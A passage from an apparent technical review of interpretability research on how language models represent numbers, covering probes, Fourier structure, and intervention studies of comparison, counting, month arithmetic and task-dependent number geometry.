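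Models that read one digit at a time, such as Google's Gemma, must first assemble the number, so the helix cannot describe them without additional steps. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a study of three-digit arithmetic, found that the digits formed a circle in Gemma's deeper layers and that linear probes for the answer performed poorly.

### Probes with waves built in

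If numbers are arranged in waves, a probe that looks for a straight line will underestimate how precisely a model represents them. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik et al., 2025) tested this on the input embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. All of these models have a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so a probe tested on 42 can't have been trained on other examples of 42 and has to identify it from the pattern of the other numbers.

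The wave probe assigns every candidate number a fixed list of sine and cosine values. It learns one matrix that reduces the embedding to 100 values and another that converts each candidate's list to 100 values. The probe's answer is the candidate whose values best match the embedding's. A number missing from the training set still has its own list, so the probe can identify it.

The wave probe recovered the exact number almost every time in nearly all the models. It beat linear, logarithmic and binary-digit probes, and it scored zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings showed little wave structure, although the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic therefore does not require waves in the input embeddings, though later layers of OLMo might create them.

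Kadlčík and colleagues say that their result contradicts the earlier finding by Zhu and colleagues that models encode numbers linearly. But the wave probe is also linear, because its scores are weighted sums of the embedding's entries. It differs from Zhu's probe in its target, matching each number on many waves at once instead of placing all numbers along one axis.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* extended the method to hidden states, using sentences about times, quantities, medicine and cooking. Wave probes recovered the number with more than 80% accuracy in nearly all layers of six models, and most of the weaker results came from the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on other middle layers. In eight models from three families, the number embeddings had the same 63 strongest frequencies.

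### A spike may not reveal the remainder

Such agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same spikes appear in how often numbers occur in text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the frequency of each number from 0 to 999 in web text and found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also found these spikes in every language model they examined and in older word embeddings such as GloVe. Round numbers are more common than their neighbours and recur every ten steps, so an embedding that recorded only how common each number is would have the same spikes.

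A more demanding test is whether a linear probe can read the remainder. Fu and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T).

The transformer's score of 85 for the last digit, mentioned earlier, is this κ at a period of 10, given as a percentage. It corresponds to 86.5% accuracy. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, was trained on the same text. Its embeddings had more power at this period than the transformer's, but its κ was near zero.

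The paper's Theorem 1 explains how this can happen. Let Φ be the total strength of the waves that repeat every T numbers. If Φ is zero, the average embedding is the same for every remainder, so no linear probe can read the remainder better than chance. A large Φ does not guarantee that a probe can read it, because for any value of Φ there are embeddings on which every linear probe performs arbitrarily close to chance.

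Fu and colleagues prove the second part with embeddings that consist of a single value:

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · (n ÷ T, rounded down).

In one of their examples, T is 10 and A is 5. If B is 0.03, then 37, 47 and 57 are at 35.09, 35.12 and 35.15, while 48 is at 40.12. Numbers with the same final digit form tight clusters, and a linear probe can separate the clusters. If B is 31 instead, 47 moves to 159, between 50 at 155 and 51 at 160, while 37 and 57 are far away at 128 and 190. The final digits are now mixed along the line, and the best linear probe is right only about 11% of the time. Φ is the same in both cases because it depends on the averages for each digit, and B shifts all these averages equally.

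Part of this result is less surprising than it sounds. With A = 1 and B = 10, the formula gives e(n) = n, the ordinary number line. Numbers ending in 7 are on average 5 larger than numbers ending in 2, which gives the line some power at a period of 10, although its spectrum has no visible spike there. The example with B = 31 is more relevant to published findings because its spectrum does have a spike.

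A probe's success depends on how far apart the groups are compared with the spread within each group. Along the best direction, this ratio was about 100 times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The LSTM had a periodic signal, but it was smaller than the differences between numbers with the same final digit. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised the LSTM's κ to 39 at a period of 10 and 85 at a period of 2.

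The theorem undermines claims that rest on a spectrum alone. It does not affect the results of Levy and Geva or Kadlčík and colleagues, whose probes recovered digits or whole numbers that were not in their training data. It also does not affect the experiments in which researchers changed hidden states and observed the model's answer.

### What makes the remainders readable

Besides the version with randomly drawn numbers, Fu and colleagues trained transformers on several other altered versions of the text. Some limited the model to short windows of text or restricted how many numbers could interact. In another, they replaced each document's numbers with a sequence of numbers from other documents, so the numbers still followed one another realistically but no longer fitted the words around them.

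| Training text | κ at a period of 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers interact | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers interact | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| No numbers interact | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn at random | near 0 |

The spikes remained in every version, but readable remainders depended on both the words around a number and the other numbers in the text. Words alone gave a κ of 45.0 and sequences of numbers alone gave 28.8, both far below the original. Even a window of two tokens, in which the model sees only the token before the one it predicts, gave 40.6.

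The transformer trained on the original text had a κ of 96 at a period of 2 but only 64 at a period of 5, lower than at 10, even though the final digit determines the remainder after division by 5. Digits with the same remainder, such as 2 and 7, lie opposite each other on a circle of ten, so a linear probe cannot group them using that circle alone. At periods of 3, 7 and 9, κ was near chance.

Larger models do better. Eight published models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, all had a κ of at least 98 at periods of 2, 5 and 10. DeepSeek-V3 also had a κ of 84 at a period of 7, where the other seven were near chance. Decimal notation does not directly show a number's remainder when divided by 7, so the largest model seems to have learned more about numbers than their final digits.

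Training on arithmetic alone can also produce readable remainders, depending on the tokenizer. Fu and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. Each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, with a possible carry, and the models developed almost perfectly readable remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. When every number fitted into one token, the sums did not wrap around, and κ stayed near chance. This agrees with the earlier result that GPT-2-XL developed no spikes when it learned single-token addition from scratch.

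The number base determines which cycles appear. Models trained on addition in base 15 developed readable remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15, but models trained in base 16 developed none. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15, unlike 16, are products of two smaller numbers with no common factor, which lets a model split the problem into two smaller cycles.

A model may not use a remainder to produce its answer, even when a probe can read it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined how several recent open models represent counts. In every model, probes could read a count's position on a cycle of 10 at the last point tested. But when the researchers rotated this cycle to represent a different count, the answer changed in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never to a number that matched the new position.

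## Which representation does a model use when it compares, counts or adds?

Probes can read a number's rough size, its digits and its remainders from the same hidden state, but showing which of them a model uses for a task requires an intervention. In intervention experiments, models used a single direction to choose the larger of two numbers, a curve to count characters, and cycles to add.

### Choosing the larger of two numbers

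*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026) traces how the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two numbers. Each prompt gave one worked example and then a question such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The model answered correctly for every pair of distinct two-digit numbers, in both orders.

By layer 13, the hidden states at the first number lie along a curve. The researchers looked for a single direction u within that space that controls the answer. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying the component along it from one run into another produces a chosen answer. If h is the hidden state in the current run, h* is the state in the other run and u has length 1, the new state is

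h′ = h + ((h* − h)·u) u.

For example, they copied this component at the first number from a run on 99 and 61 into a run on 12 and 61. The model then answered 12 instead of 61. The change made the model treat the first number as the larger one and write the digits at that position. If the direction had supplied the answer itself, the model would have written 99. This worked for 94% of 400 test pairs not used to train u.

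The comparison takes four steps:

1. At each number, the position along one direction rises with the number's size.
2. An attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second.
3. The model adds the two sizes there, along different directions.
4. MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 work out which is larger.

After the third step, the relevant part of the hidden state is

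x = f₁(y₁)·v₁ + f₂(y₂)·v₂,

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are the two directions, and f₁ and f₂ give the positions along them. The directions are almost perpendicular (their cosine is −0.08). If they were the same, the model would have only a total, and 70 and 30 would look the same as 30 and 70. With separate directions, every ordered pair has its own point in a plane, and a straight line can divide the pairs whose first number is larger from the rest.

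The neurons make the comparison in two steps. Some neurons in layer 14 respond only when the numbers fall in a certain region of the plane, while others compare the numbers within such a region. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results and respond positively whenever the second number is larger, whatever the two numbers are. Hindupur and colleagues identified twelve important neurons, six in each layer, out of 37,888. Holding those twelve at their original values greatly weakened the effect of changing the plane.

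The table shows how often copying each part from another run reversed the model's choice, judged by the first digit of its answer.

| Part copied | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| u, at the first number | 94% | – |
| v₁, at the second number | 71% | – |
| v₂, at the second number | 0% | 79% |
| The plane of v₁ and v₂ | 81% | 95% |
| Whole hidden state at layer 14 | 83% | 99% |

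Two of the 3,584 dimensions therefore affect the choice nearly as much as the whole hidden state does. The whole state also carries information about the digits that those two dimensions leave out. When the researchers copied the whole layer-13 state at the second number from a run on 55 and 70 into a run on 55 and 33, the model answered 30, combining the 3 from 33 with the 0 from 70. The digits the model writes are thus separate from the size it uses to choose between the numbers.

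Copying the whole layer 13 state at the first number reversed the choice in only 7% of cases. This result is harder to explain, because that state includes the component along u. Something else in the state must counteract it. Because the method trains u to reverse answers, u may also have more influence in these experiments than in a normal run. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can find shortcuts. The evidence for v₂ avoids this problem because v₂ was found without reference to the answers. It is the direction of greatest variation at the second number, and it still reversed 79% of choices.

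The researchers summarise the position along the direction u by the curve p·log(y) + q, where p and q are constants. They do not compare this with a straight line, although a straight line fits log(y) itself with an R² of 0.93 between 10 and 99. The exact shape matters little for choosing the larger number, because any increasing function of y keeps the numbers in order. A compressed scale is therefore enough, provided that noise does not blur close numbers together. The experiments tested only pairs more than 10 apart with different first digits, so they don't show whether the model uses the same direction to choose between 47 and 48.

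With three numbers, the model again represents each number's size along a separate direction. At the second and third numbers, it also encodes whether that number is the largest so far, and a later attention head attends to the position of the largest number. The evidence here is weaker because editing the representation of the first or second number's size at the third number's position shifted the answer scores but rarely changed the answer.

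An earlier study, *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024), found a similar direction for facts that the prompt does not state. The researchers asked models questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. Five components found with partial least squares predicted the birth years in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with an R² above 0.8. Shifting the second person's hidden state along the first component changed more answers than a random shift, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. The advantage over random shifts was small for the latitudes of places, which Llama could barely compare. The researchers counted any changed answer as an effect, without checking whether a shift toward a later birth year changed the answer in the right direction.

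### Counting characters up to a line break

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curved representation for a different task, predicting line breaks. Many documents start a new line when the next word would exceed a fixed width. To predict the break, a model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In one example, the maximum width was 50 characters and the current line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicted a new line.

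The average hidden states for character counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve rather than a straight line, although a linear probe could read the count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. Capturing 95% of the curve's variation takes six dimensions. The researchers also found ten features, directions that are each active only over a certain range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. These ranges widen as the count grows, so the model distinguishes large counts less finely, as on a compressed scale.

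When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state in these six dimensions with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction about the line break. Removing the dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

The model finds the remaining space with attention heads that compare the current count with the line width. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying matching entries of two vectors and adding the results. In a simplified version with a single circle, let the count i have the angle αi and the width k the angle αk. If the head rotates the count by a further αd, the score is

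cos(α(k − i − d)),

which is highest when exactly d characters remain. The head then attends strongly to the line break that carries the width. On a single straight axis, the score would be the product i × k. A count of 42 with a width of 50 gives 2,100, but so does a count of 60 with a width of 35, even though the line has eight characters left in the first case and has overrun by 25 in the second.

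The actual curve is more complicated than a circle, but the weights of one such head align each count with a slightly larger width. Before this step, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25, and afterwards the cosine of the best-matching pairs is close to 1. A single head's output would be similar with 5 and 17 characters left, so the model combines several heads that respond most strongly at different distances.

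With a straight axis, a model could still subtract by copying the width to the current token and subtracting the count there. Gurnee and colleagues give precision as a second reason for the curve. To keep 150 counts equally distinct on one axis, the model would need very large values at one end. Transformers rescale hidden states before each computation, which squeezes such values together. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without making the vectors much longer.

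The remaining space is a context-relative quantity, since a count of 42 leaves 8 characters in a line of 50 and 38 in a line of 80. Unlike the relative scale (n − m)/s, it is only a difference from a reference value, with no division by a spread. The model computes the remaining space because the task depends on it, but the early layers also contain the count itself, so the relative value does not replace the absolute one.

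The model can also use the wrong reference point. Gurnee and colleagues inserted the characters "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length. In listings of changes to computer code, this string marks a place where counting might start. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break now also attended to "@@", and the model stopped favouring a line break. Most of the other 179 two-character strings they tried had only moderate effects.

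In its late layers, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, and both representations curve only moderately. When the two are added, a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that do not. Qwen represents two numbers in much the same way when it finds the larger one, so the curvature seems to matter more for counting and subtraction than for the final comparison.

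### Counts that do not reach the answer

Whether a count that a linear probe can read affects a model's answer can depend on where in the prompt researchers intervene. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* asked six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters to count identical items. A linear probe could read the count at the end of the prompt at every depth tested, but shifting the hidden state there along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer. Shifting the count at every item, from the middle layers onward, moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift in three of the models and had no effect in the other three.

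Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, studied questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. Probes recovered the count in Qwen3-8B with an R² above 0.99, yet the model wrote the right number only 7% of the time. Garcia attributes the errors to the final step, which converts hidden states into token scores, because the direction that represents the count is almost perpendicular to the vectors for the digits. But the cosines between them are at most 0.032, about what unrelated directions would have in 4,096 dimensions, and later layers can change the direction that represents the count before the model uses it.

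Garcia's attempts to repair the model also point to a problem before the final step. Retraining only the nine digit vectors raised accuracy from 14% to 61% when the model had to choose among the digits, but lowered it from 7% to 0% when the model could write anything. Training a small set of added weights in the attention layers gave 83% accuracy when the model could write anything. The count was present in the model, but apparently was not being carried to the place where the model writes the answer.

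### Adding months in base ten

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The names of the months form a circle in many models' hidden states, so a model could in principle go halfway round the circle instead. On questions where the step was no longer than one full cycle, Llama-3.1-8B was right 82% of the time for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours.

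Distributed alignment search showed that the model combines the starting month and the number of steps at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. A circle of months is present at the token for August, but probes detected no reliable circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the addition.

The researchers copied the part of the hidden state that holds the result from one kind of question into another to identify what the model had computed. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce February. Copying in the other direction produced 14, or sometimes 114. The section on exact values explained this ambiguity. Month questions whose sums were 3 and 15 both have March as their answer, but copying their results into an addition prompt gave different numbers, even though 3 and 15 would be the same point on a cycle of 12.

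This also helps explain some wrong answers. When the model got a question about months wrong, copying still revealed the correct sum in 63% of the interventions. For example, when asked which month is twenty months after October, the model could reach 30 but then fail to convert it to June.

Feucht and colleagues then trained probes for the cycles on ordinary addition only, and used those probes to change answers about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", setting the cycles to 6 instead of 7 should change the answer from July to June. Answers moved towards the intended values in all three tasks, even though the cycles had lengths such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7, 12 or 24. But the researchers had to make the cycles ten times their normal strength, which suggests that other parts of the hidden state also influence the answer.

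The tasks share neurons as well as directions. Of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified for addition in layer 18, about 15 also met their threshold on the month and weekday tasks, and nearly all met it on the hour task. The combined output of the neurons that share a period points to the angle of the sum. When the model adds 18 and 4, for example, the combined output of the neurons with a period of 5 points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

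### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

An earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), examined Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. It concluded that these models do arithmetic by combining many partial rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by following a single method. When the smaller Llama model computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or the size of one of the inputs. Each neuron adds a little to the score of the correct answer, 158.

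In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. An automatic test matched 91% of these neurons to at least one heuristic. Switching off the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems it applied to. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were specific to it.

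The researchers also found that when the model got a problem wrong, the matching neurons together added slightly less to the score of the correct answer than when it got a problem right. A shortage of relevant rules did not cause these errors, because the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average.

These results are largely compatible with cycles. A neuron that responds when the result leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 10 covers one part of a cycle of 10. A neuron that responds when the result is between 150 and 180 supplies the rough size that short cycles lack. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. They see the rules as separate and memorised, whereas the Clock algorithm combines whole angles systematically.

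The coordinated outputs that Feucht and colleagues found are better evidence for a shared method than neuron removal or occasional errors can provide, at least in one layer of one Llama model. Individually, those neurons look like heuristics, but together they compute the position of the sum on each cycle. The comparison neurons in Qwen are similar, since local rules in one layer become a general comparison in the next. Removing a neuron cannot easily distinguish a shared method from separate heuristics, because losing part of a cycle would also harm some problems more than others. Occasional errors cannot distinguish them either, because noisy angles would also produce such errors.

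*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) extended the heuristics account to other kinds of prompt by testing three Llama-3 models on the same calculations written as equations, Python code and word problems. In Llama-3-8B, many of the neurons shared across formats respond to properties of the result. For addition written as equations, 808 matched a digit pattern in the result, 596 a remainder and 387 a range, with some neurons counted more than once. Digit patterns and remainders overlap because, for example, a number ending in 7 always leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 10.

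When the model solved a problem in one format but not in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of multiplications, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share one mechanism, which sometimes ends up in the wrong state. But these neurons help produce the answer, so copying their activity may just carry over the right answer from the successful run. The result shows that the formats share an output stage, but not where the failed run first went wrong.

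### What the task requires

The representations that affect the answer preserve what the task needs. Comparison needs order, which a short cycle loses: on a cycle of 10, 47 is at 7 and 52 is at 2. Exact addition needs the final digit, which a noisy scale can lose. A logarithmic scale has a further drawback for addition, because

ln(4) + ln(5) = ln(20),

so adding positions on the scale multiplies the numbers. A model could keep a logarithmic scale for comparison and use cycles to add the same numbers.

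Line breaking depends on the difference between the current line's length and a limit that varies between documents. The curved representation lets an attention head respond to a particular difference whatever the limit is. Nearly straight representations are enough when the model only has to determine whether the next word fits.

This explanation fits the results well, but the studies weren't designed to test it. The evidence on comparison comes from Qwen, on months from Llama, and on line breaks from Claude, so differences between tasks could partly be differences between models. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that their conclusions may not apply to models with single-digit tokens, such as Qwen.

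The general findings have more support than the detailed mechanisms. Three models have a direction that affects comparisons of birth years, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that replacing a number's cycles affected addition in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama. But researchers have traced the copying head and the twelve comparison neurons only in Qwen2.5-7B, the conversion from sums to months only in Llama-3.1-8B, and the line-breaking mechanism in this much detail only in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of these experiments also used short prompts that called for an immediate answer, so they provide little evidence about models that write out their working first.

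A direct test would use one model and the same pairs of numbers for both comparison and addition. Researchers could change the size direction while keeping the cycles fixed, then change the cycles while keeping the size direction fixed. If the task determines which representation the model uses, changing the size direction should mainly affect which number it picks as larger, and changing the short cycles should mainly affect the final digit of the sum. Pairs such as 47 and 48 would be especially informative, because a noisy size scale may not separate them, so the model may need their digits even to order them.

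## Does the representation of a number change with its task, unit or surrounding text?

A model can compare two numbers using one part of a hidden state and add them using another part, without changing how it represents either number. If that representation is absolute, one fixed rule should recover each number whatever text surrounds it.

### Probes that carry over to new text

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* comes close to testing this. Using Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers trained one set of wave probes on numbers in ordinary sentences and another on numbers in synthetic maths prompts. Both sets worked on new numbers in the type of text they were trained on. The probes trained on sentences also worked on maths prompts, but those trained on maths prompts did much worse on sentences.

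A single probe that works on both varied sentences and synthetic maths prompts is evidence for an absolute representation. Probes trained on the maths prompts fail on the sentences, but this is not evidence against such a representation, because the maths prompts vary so little that a probe can rely on features that happen to be constant there. A probe trained on varied sentences has to use features that stay the same across them.

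Other evidence for stability is less direct. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* trained probes to detect wrong answers to bare sums. The probes were still about 85% accurate on sums within written-out reasoning, but they detected errors rather than values. In a control by Cacioli, distances between hidden states varied with the number rather than with the sentence around it.

The wave probes identify which number a token stands for, but they don't show whether the axis for its size is also absolute. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) found that linear probes could read the last number in a sequence almost perfectly in early layers, but less accurately after layer 8. The researchers suggest that the value becomes mixed with other information from the context. They fitted the probes to the hidden states, so the decline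 shows that the value became harder to read linearly, but not whether the scale moved or stretched.

### The same shape in different directions

In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed the numbers from 1 to 9 in sentences for different tasks. Some sentences stated a quantity, such as "I have a total of 3 apples", while others compared numbers, did arithmetic, named the next or previous number, or classified a number as odd or prime. They studied BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 further trained on mathematics, mostly using hidden states from three quarters of the way through the layers.

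Hu and colleagues measured how much of the variation in one task lay along the main directions of another in the mathematical model. This overlap was usually below 0.2, although it reached 0.36 to 0.42 between naming the next number and naming the previous one. They conclude that tasks occupy separate subspaces. But they used individual hidden states rather than averages over each task's five sentences, so the measure also reflects differences in wording. Two tasks could share a number axis and still overlap little if most of the variation came from their sentences.

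They then compared the arrangement of the nine numbers in different tasks with Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and resizes one set of points to match another as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch, called the disparity, is

M² = min ‖s·X·R + t − Y‖²,

where X and Y hold the hidden states of the numbers in two tasks, R is a rotation, t is a shift and s is a scale factor. The average disparity was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 after the researchers shuffled the numbers. The numbers therefore keep nearly the same relative distances from one task to another, even if they lie along different directions.

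Parity and primality fitted this pattern less well. In the mathematical model, the axis separating odd from even numbers was almost perpendicular to the size axis, at 88.8°. The axis separating primes from composites was at 68.8° to the size axis, but some tilt is expected because the composites from 4 to 9 average 6.75 and the primes from 2 to 7 average 4.25. However, one example sentence for parity was "The set of odd numbers includes three", so the hidden state at "three" could reflect the earlier word "odd".

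### Why the alignment cannot detect rescaling

The Procrustes scale factor removes the change that a test of context-relativity should measure. In the example from the start of this reference, a relative scale places 40, 50 and 60 at −0.2, 0 and 0.2 when the numbers in the prompt range from 0 to 100, and at −1, 0 and 1 when they range from 40 to 60. Multiplying the first set of positions by 5 gives the second, so a fully relative representation would have zero disparity, the same as an absolute one.

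Hu and colleagues also measured similarity with canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of the hidden-state components in one task that correlates with a weighted sum in another. The correlations were about 0.80 to 0.90 for most pairs of tasks. This method is even less able to detect rescaling, because a correlation does not change when one side is multiplied by a positive constant, and the method can also stretch different directions by different amounts.

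These correlations also need a baseline, because the method can find strong correlations between small, unrelated datasets. With 45 examples (nine numbers in five sentences) and 20 components per task, random data would give an average squared correlation of about 20/44, equivalent to a correlation of 0.67.

Hu and colleagues also scaled every hidden state to the same length before the analysis, which removed some differences in scale even before the alignment. Reporting the fitted value of s for each pair of tasks would recover part of the missing information. But every task used the numbers 1 to 9, so the study did not vary the range, which a relative scale would depend on.

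One result suggests that the spacing changes with the task. In the mathematical model, larger numbers had more similar hidden states than smaller numbers did when the task was to name a larger number or the next number. This size effect was absent when the task was to name a smaller number or the previous one. The wording may explain the difference. In "A number bigger than two is three", the number before the target is smaller than the target, while in "The number before four is three", it is larger. Attention can mix that earlier number into the hidden state at "three".

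### Dates that form a circle or clusters

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's representations of the same dates form different shapes depending on the question. Each prompt described three people and a date for each, as in "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", and ended with an unfinished sentence that the model had to complete with a name.

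Supervised multidimensional scaling starts with a proposed shape. For a circle, the researchers calculate how far apart each pair of dates would be on it, which puts 31 December close to 1 January. They then find a linear projection W of the hidden states into three dimensions whose distances ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ best match the calculated ones. They repeat this for lines, logarithmic lines and clusters to see which shape fits new examples best.

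In Llama-3.2-3B, the hidden states at the end of the prompt formed a circle when the question was who did something first. They formed separate clusters when the question was about temperature or who was born in a particular season. Tiblias and colleagues conclude that the model reshapes its representation to suit the task.

However, the change appears at the end of the prompt rather than at the dates, because the question comes after the dates and cannot affect the hidden states there. Tiblias and colleagues show that the model carries different information forward for different questions, while the original representation of the date stays the same.

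The clusters may come from the wording of the question rather than from the dates. One example question, "The only person born in spring is", names the season, and the correct person's birthday always falls within it. Hidden states that encoded only the word "spring" would therefore form the same clusters. The fit scores, where higher is better, are consistent with this explanation. The best shape scored 6.8 to 8.4 for seasons in three base models, compared with 2.1 to 3.1 for the question about who was first.

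The circle also seems poorly suited to finding who did something first within a year, because it puts 1 January and 31 December next to each other, and the task requires them to be at opposite ends of a line. The circle therefore looks more like a general representation of the calendar than an adaptation to this task.

The researchers also added noise to the first-layer hidden states at the dates. Noise in as few as two of the dimensions they had found reduced accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model evidently uses the early date information, but this experiment did not test whether it uses the circle or clusters that appear later.

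### Pulling odd and even numbers apart

To answer a yes-or-no question about numbers, a model has to separate them into two groups, which may not follow numerical order. If the question is whether a number is even, 2 belongs with 200 but not with its neighbour 3. Zhang, Lin and Chen (2026) argue in *The Geometric Price of Discrete Logic* that a model creates the boundary between such groups by distorting the arrangement of the numbers.

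They gave a Qwen2.5 model the numbers from 1 to 200, as numerals and words, and kept only the cases it could answer correctly. One task was simply to repeat the number. The others asked whether it was above 100, odd or even, or prime, and a final task added misleading pressure, such as "The professor believes this number is even". For each number i, the researchers measured how a task changed its hidden state, compared with repeating it, and subtracted the average change over all numbers:

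vᵢ = (xᵢ in the task − xᵢ when repeating) − average change.

They then removed the part of vᵢ along the original hidden state and calculated the cosine between the remaining directions for pairs of numbers. A cosine of 1 means that a task moves two numbers in the same direction, and −1 means in opposite directions.

| Task | Numbers in the same class | Numbers in different classes |
|---|---|---|
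| Above 100 | 0.64 | −0.20 |
| Odd or even | 0.58 | −0.24 |
| Prime | 0.41 | −0.12 |
| Misleading pressure | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Subtracting the average would make the two classes appear to move in opposing directions even if both had moved the same way by different amounts. For example, if a task moved every even number by 3 units and every odd number by 1, and there were equally many of each, the values after subtraction would be +1 and −1. The negative values therefore do not establish Zhang and colleagues' interpretation that the model pushes the two classes in opposing directions. The table does show that the change depends on the class, since numbers in the same class move together more than numbers in different classes.

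Zhang and colleagues measured these values just before the output layer, where the hidden state at the end of a prompt must differ between an "odd" answer and an "even" one. Some of the separation may therefore represent the answer rather than the number. They also compared layers and found that the classes diverged most at layer 19 for size, layer 24 for parity and layer 21 for primality. Differences before the last layers could also reflect the answer, because a model can compute it well before writing it.

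To test whether the model uses this separation, the researchers subtracted, while the model was running, the change characteristic of each class. Accuracy on parity fell from 100% to 38.57%. They describe this both as chance and as worse than chance, but chance is 50% on a question with two possible answers, so it is worse. A model that gave the same answer to every number could also score 38.57% if the earlier filtering had left more odd numbers than even ones, or the reverse. Subtracting random changes of the same size would be a useful control.

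The parity results complement Hu and colleagues' work, in which parity and primality also aligned less well with the other tasks. Both studies suggest that classifying numbers adds distinctions to the representation, such as odd versus even, that a number line doesn't capture. A model could represent these distinctions alongside an absolute size scale without changing any number's position on that scale.

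### Years measured from the present

A representation can also be relative to a reference point that the prompt does not mention. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. In a control, they called the same numerals "numbers" instead of "years".

They compared the ratings with an ordinary logarithmic scale and with a logarithmic scale measured from a reference year R. For two years i and j on the same side of R, the distance on the second scale is

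d = | ln|R − i| − ln|R − j| |.

If the two years are on opposite sides of R, the two logarithms are added. With R set to 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is ln(20) − ln(10) = 0.69, but the distance between 1615 and 1625 is only 0.02. On an ordinary logarithmic scale, both distances are less than 0.01, and the earlier pair is slightly further apart.

The models' similarity ratings for the same numerals depended on what the prompt called them. When it called them numbers, the ordinary logarithmic scale best predicted most models' ratings. When it called them years, the scale centred on 2025 worked best for most models, and this pattern was clearer in larger models.

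The exact reference point is less certain, because Li and colleagues chose 2025 in advance. When they let the reference year vary, they generally could not interpret the results, because the ratings also reflected digits and meanings. A separate search for the region where neighbouring years seemed least alike gave fairly clear estimates for only five models: 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini-2.0-flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o.

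The researchers looked for a cause inside the open models by selecting neurons that responded more strongly when the same digits followed "Year" than when they followed "Number". In several models, the average activity of these neurons was lowest at a particular year and rose for earlier and later years, and this pattern was clearest in the larger models. In the best-fitting layer of Qwen2.5-72B, logarithmic distance from 2025 accounted for 76% of the variation in their activity for past years.

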